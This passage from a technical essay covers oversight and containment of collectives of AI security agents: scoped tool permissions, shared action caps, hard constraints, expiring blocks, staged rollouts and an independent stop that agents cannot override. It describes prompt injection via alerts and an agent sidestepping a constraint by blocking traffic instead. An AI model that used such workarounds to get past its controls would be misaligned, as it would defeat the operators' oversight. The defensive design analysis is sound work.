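| Staged rollout | One bad update breaking every machine | Most machines wait longer for good updates | Field record (failures without it) |
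| Diverse detectors | Several agents making the same mistake | More systems to maintain | Experiment, with mixed results |
| Independent stop | A faulty collective that keeps acting | The network loses its automatic defense | Argument |

### Narrow permissions and protected assets

AgenticCyOps, a design by Mitra and colleagues, divides security work into four phases (monitoring, analysis, administration and reporting) and assigns an agent to each. Each agent can use only the tools for its own phase. For example, the monitoring agent can query the software that watches individual computers, but it can't change anyone's access rights. A central host passes work between the agents and rejects requests for tools outside an agent's phase.

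Suppose an attacker hides a command in an alert, and the monitoring agent responds by requesting administrator rights for the attacker. The host rejects the request because the monitoring agent has no access to the tool that grants those rights, so the attack fails even though it fooled the agent.

Mitra and colleagues traced four attacks through the design on paper, and the design stopped three of them within the first two steps. In the fourth, the reporting agent sends false threat information to partner organizations, whose defenses then raise many false alarms. The design restricts what the agent can send but can't control what the partners accept.

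AgenticCyOps also counts trust boundaries, the places where one component accepts input from another without independently checking it. If all four agents can use all 16 tools, there are 64 such connections from agents to tools. Tool replies, shared memory, messages between agents and outside feeds bring the total to 200. The AgenticCyOps design has 56, or 72% fewer, and each has at least one check.

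That percentage depends on a very permissive starting point. Giving each tool to one agent instead of four is alone enough to reduce the 64 connections to 16. The count also gives every connection equal weight, regardless of how dangerous it is. The administering agent can still change the firewall and people's access rights, so it could do most of the harm a wrong response can cause.

Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the structure but didn't attack a running system. They also didn't measure how much the checks slow the defense. The host is a single point of failure, and an attacker who took over a verifier could undermine the checks. The researchers suggest making checks stricter for actions that are harder to reverse, so a ten-minute block wouldn't have to wait as long as a deletion.

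A protected-asset list bars every agent from acting on certain machines, accounts or files, such as the Windows file that McAfee's program quarantined in 2010.

The drawback is that attackers look for the same assets. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that ransomware groups have been targeting backup systems, login services and the software that manages virtual machines. Most organizations would want all three on the list. A reasonable compromise is to forbid only drastic actions on those systems, so an agent could still cut a backup server's internet connection but couldn't shut the server down.

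### Counting the whole group's actions

Suppose a company has 60 workstations and ten defensive agents, each allowed to isolate up to five machines, only about 8% of the network. If a harmless new program makes every workstation look infected, the agents can isolate 50 machines without any agent exceeding its limit. Adding more agents would raise that total further.

If the company instead let each agent isolate one machine, the group would still be limited to ten, but an agent with five infected machines in its department could isolate only one of them, even if the other nine agents had nothing to do. A shared cap of ten avoids this problem because any agent can use whatever remains of it.

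A shared cap on isolated machines needs a counter that reserves a slot before an agent acts. Otherwise, under a cap of ten, two agents could both read a count of nine and each isolate another machine, bringing the total to eleven. The component that carries out isolations should enforce the count, so that no agent can bypass it. If that component loses contact with the counter, it should refuse new isolations or allow each agent a very small number.

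The counter should also measure effects, because disabling a network switch is one action but might disconnect 20 workstations. Two file servers that back each other up need a separate rule that allows only one of them to be offline at a time.

A cap on simultaneous isolations doesn't limit the total over time. If each isolation lasts an hour, a cap of ten still allows 240 a day. The cap also limits the defense against real attacks. If a worm infected 30 machines, the system could isolate only ten of them at once, and an attacker could use up all ten slots with false alarms on unimportant machines before attacking the one that matters. Reserving a few slots for servers would help, as would letting a person raise the cap.

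None of Mitra and colleagues' five design principles limits how many actions the agents can take at once, and nobody appears to have tested how high a group-wide cap should be.

### Forbidding an action instead of penalizing it

A learning agent may still isolate the payroll server even if its designer deducts points from its reward for doing so. If the penalty is 10 points and the agent expects isolation to prevent 15 points of damage, isolating the server gives it a higher expected reward.

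A hard action constraint removes the option altogether. Let π(a|o) be the probability that the agent would choose action a after observation o, and let m(a) be 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. The system then draws the action from

$$\pi'(a\mid o)=\frac{m(a)\,\pi(a\mid o)}{\sum_b m(b)\,\pi(b\mid o)}$$

Forbidden actions now have a probability of exactly zero, and the division makes the probabilities of the allowed actions add up to one. At least one action, such as doing nothing, must always be allowed.

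Even a successful penalty rarely brings the probability of a forbidden action to zero. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of isolating the payroll server at each step, it has about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 500 steps. The agent also learns from a penalty only by incurring it in training, so it may not learn to spare a server that the simulator didn't include. An enormous penalty can also make the agent do nothing about a real attack.

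Hard constraints have a different weakness, which is that they forbid particular actions rather than results. An agent that isn't allowed to isolate the payroll server might block all traffic between the server and the office, which has the same effect. The designer could instead require that the office can always reach the server, but the system would then have to predict the effect of every action. Either kind of constraint fails if the company replaces the server and nobody updates the constraint.

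Agents should also train with the constraints in place, or they may waste turns on orders the system blocks, as agents in CAGE Challenge 4 did when they couldn't tell they were busy. Hard constraints suit the few actions that an agent should never take alone. For most decisions, a penalty works better because it lets the agent weigh drawbacks against benefits.

### Expiry and rollback

Suppose a defense system wrongly blocks four addresses a day, and people take an average of five days to notice and remove each block. At any time, about 4 × 5 = 20 wrong blocks are in force. If every block expires after an hour, the average falls to 4/24, or about 0.17.

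Letting a block expire corrects an agent's mistake only if the agent doesn't repeat it. If a blocked address still looks suspicious after an hour, the agent will block it again, so the system should limit how often an agent can renew a block without asking a person. A patient attacker can also wait for the block to expire. Expiry is therefore best for quick, mild responses that give people time to investigate.

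The best evidence for expiry is Welchia's built-in end date, but that is one case, and it involved a worm, not a block.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Uninstalling a faulty Windows update, for example, also removes all the working fixes in it. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes an alternative called Known Issue Rollback, which reverses only the change that caused the problem.

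An organization needs to test its rollback under realistic conditions, because a fault may disable the tools that would fix it, as McAfee's did. A good test would include a machine that is offline and can't start normally. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the company's sensor can now detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help. This should work even when the machine is offline.

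Rollback can be a mistake, as when Mechanical Phish withdrew all its patches in the 2016 contest. A safer automatic rule would undo only the latest change and check whether that helped before undoing anything else.

### A staged rollout on 10,000 machines

Suppose a company installs an update on 100 of 10,000 machines, then widens the group to 1,000, and then to all 10,000. The update is faulty and breaks every machine it reaches. At each of the first two stages, or rings, the company has a 90% chance of catching the fault before widening the group again.

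| Outcome | Probability | Machines affected | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in the ring of 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Caught in the ring of 1,000 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Missed in both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

The expected number of affected machines is 280, compared with 10,000 if the company updates them all at once. This assumes that the 1,000 machines include the first 100, that the rollout stops as soon as someone catches the fault, and that the two chances of catching it are independent.

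The weakest assumption is that the two rings miss faults independently. A fault might appear only on payroll day, or only on a laptop model that neither ring contains. If the second ring misses every fault the first missed, the expected number rises to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090. Rarer faults are also harder to catch. If an update breaks one machine in a hundred, a random ring of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no affected machine.

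The first ring should therefore include every important type of machine. Some companies will hesitate to include a payroll server, and Microsoft's guidance for Defender suggests putting lower-value machines in the earlier rings. Starting with lower-value machines limits the damage from a bad update but makes the first ring less like the rest of the network.

A staged rollout also can't stop faults that nobody notices. CrowdStrike's 2024 update crashed machines, so almost any first ring would have revealed the problem. A patch that gives the edges of pictures the wrong colors could pass through every ring unnoticed.

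Rolling out the update in rings delays it for most machines. If the company waits one day after the first ring and two days after the second, 9,900 machines go without the update for one day, and 9,000 of those go without it for another two. The total is 27,900 machine-days of exposure.

If 1% of updates are as bad as this one, the rollout saves an average of 0.01 × (10,000 − 280) ≈ 97 machines per update. Let h be the share of unpatched machines that attackers take over each day. The delay then costs about 27,900 × h machines. If a hacked machine is as bad as a broken one, the rollout is worthwhile as long as

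$$h<\frac{97}{27{,}900}\approx 0.35\%\text{ per day}$$

If a hacked machine is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.035%. At h = 0.01% the delay costs about three machines and the rollout is clearly worthwhile. At 1% it costs almost 280, and the company should update everything at once. (This leaves out the extra wait for a corrected version when an update turns out to be faulty.)

Shortening the stages from days to one hour and two hours cuts exposure to about 1,160 machine-days and raises the threshold to around 8% a day. But the company would have less time to notice a fault, so its chance of catching one might fall below 90%.

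### How long to wait before patching

System administrators faced this tradeoff long before AI agents did. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, recommended installing a patch at the earliest time t when

$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}}+e_{\text{patch}}\le p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

The left side is the chance that the patch is faulty times the cost of recovering from it, plus the cost of installing it. The right side is the chance of a break-in times its cost. As time passes, other people try the patch and expose its faults, while more attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

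Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of flaws. Patches existed for 112 of them, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the faults in these 20 patches took more than 17.5 days to become public. Vendors replaced 19 of the 20, and three of the replacements were faulty too. Problems came to light noticeably more slowly after about 10 days, and more slowly still after 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those times.

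Waiting 17.5 days reduced the risk of a faulty patch only from 18% to about 10%, because ten of the 102 patches that still seemed sound had undetected faults. Beattie and colleagues also couldn't measure the chance of a break-in, which is half of their rule. They noted that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because somebody has to install a patch first. A staged rollout solves that problem, since a company's own first ring of machines tests the patch.

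Attackers now often exploit flaws before either deadline. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026. In 23% of cases, exploitation began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. That share was down from 29% in 2025, but the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80.

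Other measures give much shorter times. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median time for flaws to reach the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025. This list and VulnCheck's include different flaws, so the two medians aren't comparable. Kutscher gives an estimated mean of minus seven days for 2025, so on average exploitation began a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could pull a mean far below zero.

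Ten days is too long for a flaw that attackers are already using, but such flaws are rare. Garrity's count of newly exploited flaws was only 1.4% of the number published in the same period. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number published had grown sharply.

Sorting flaws by risk therefore makes more sense than waiting a fixed time for all of them. In June 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to do this. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* explains that agencies have three days to fix a flaw if attackers are already using it, can fully automate the attack, can use it to take control of the system, and can reach the affected machine from the internet. At one large agency, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline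 and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet these deadlines, so there are no results yet. One former CISA official doubts that three days is achievable. A rollout that spends three days on its first two rings would use all the available time, so the rings would have to take hours for the most urgent flaws.

In most organizations, though, staged rollouts probably cause little of the delay. CyberScoop cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025 and took a median of 43 days to do so. Removing a three-day rollout would hardly change either figure.

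### What changed after the CrowdStrike outage

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike released new program code in stages but sent detection updates to all customers at once. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that the company sends 10 to 12 detection updates a day and now tests them the same way it tests code. According to SecurityWeek, a CrowdStrike vice president told Congress that the updates now go out to gradually larger groups and that the company can reverse them if it detects a problem.

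Customers can also choose a later schedule for critical machines, or lock them to one version of the detection updates. A locked machine avoids later bad updates but also misses new detections. CrowdStrike faces a similar tradeoff across all its customers. If each update took a day to pass through the rings, the last customers would always be about a dozen updates behind.

Microsoft announced that it would require security companies to release updates gradually, according to a Cybersecurity Dive article on Channel Dive. To make failures less destructive, it also released the Windows endpoint security platform on 17 November 2026. The platform lets security products monitor and block activity without running their own code in the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* states that Windows can recover if one of these products causes a problem during startup.

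Experts told Cybersecurity Dive in March 2026 that security products running outside the kernel would be slower and easier for malware to tamper with. CrowdStrike plans to support the new platform in early 2027, but describes the platform as an addition to its kernel-level protection, so a faulty kernel driver could still crash a customer's machine.

There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works, and the best evidence for staged rollout is still the 2024 outage itself. CrowdStrike's review a year later omits the most useful figure, the number of bad updates that the early rings caught. A few years without another outage wouldn't prove much either, because the company sends 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, and a single one caused the 2024 outage.

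### Diverse detectors and an independent stop

The evidence that diversity helps is mixed. The CrowdStrike outage didn't affect Linux and macOS computers, but most of the false explanations that misled GPT-4o also misled GPT-4.1.

Giving two agents different evidence may help more than giving them different models. One agent could read the logs while the other checks whether anyone has opened a decoy file, a fact that a forged log entry can't change. The organization would then have two systems to maintain, and it would miss some attacks if it required both agents to agree. Running both on the same past incidents would show how many mistakes they share.

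An independent stop is for cases where the other limits have failed. It shouldn't rely on the agents' cooperation, their network connection or any account they control. For example, the firewall and the login service can accept an agent's commands only while the agent holds a valid permit, which a separate system renews every five minutes. If that system stops renewing permits, then within five minutes no agent can start a new response action.

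However, a fault in the permit system would also stop the defense, and an attacker who took control of the permit system could do the same. Existing blocks would stay in place until they expired or somebody removed them.

The stop also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the agents' reports. A simple program could try to log in to the payroll server every minute, as an employee would, and halt response actions if several attempts fail. An attacker could cause the same failures, so the program should leave detection running and alert a person immediately.

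Windows' new startup recovery applies a similar idea to a single machine, because the operating system can recover without relying on the faulty security product. The idea remains untested on a whole collective of agents. An organization could start testing it by disconnecting its agents from their controller during a drill, ordering a stop, and timing how long they continue to act.
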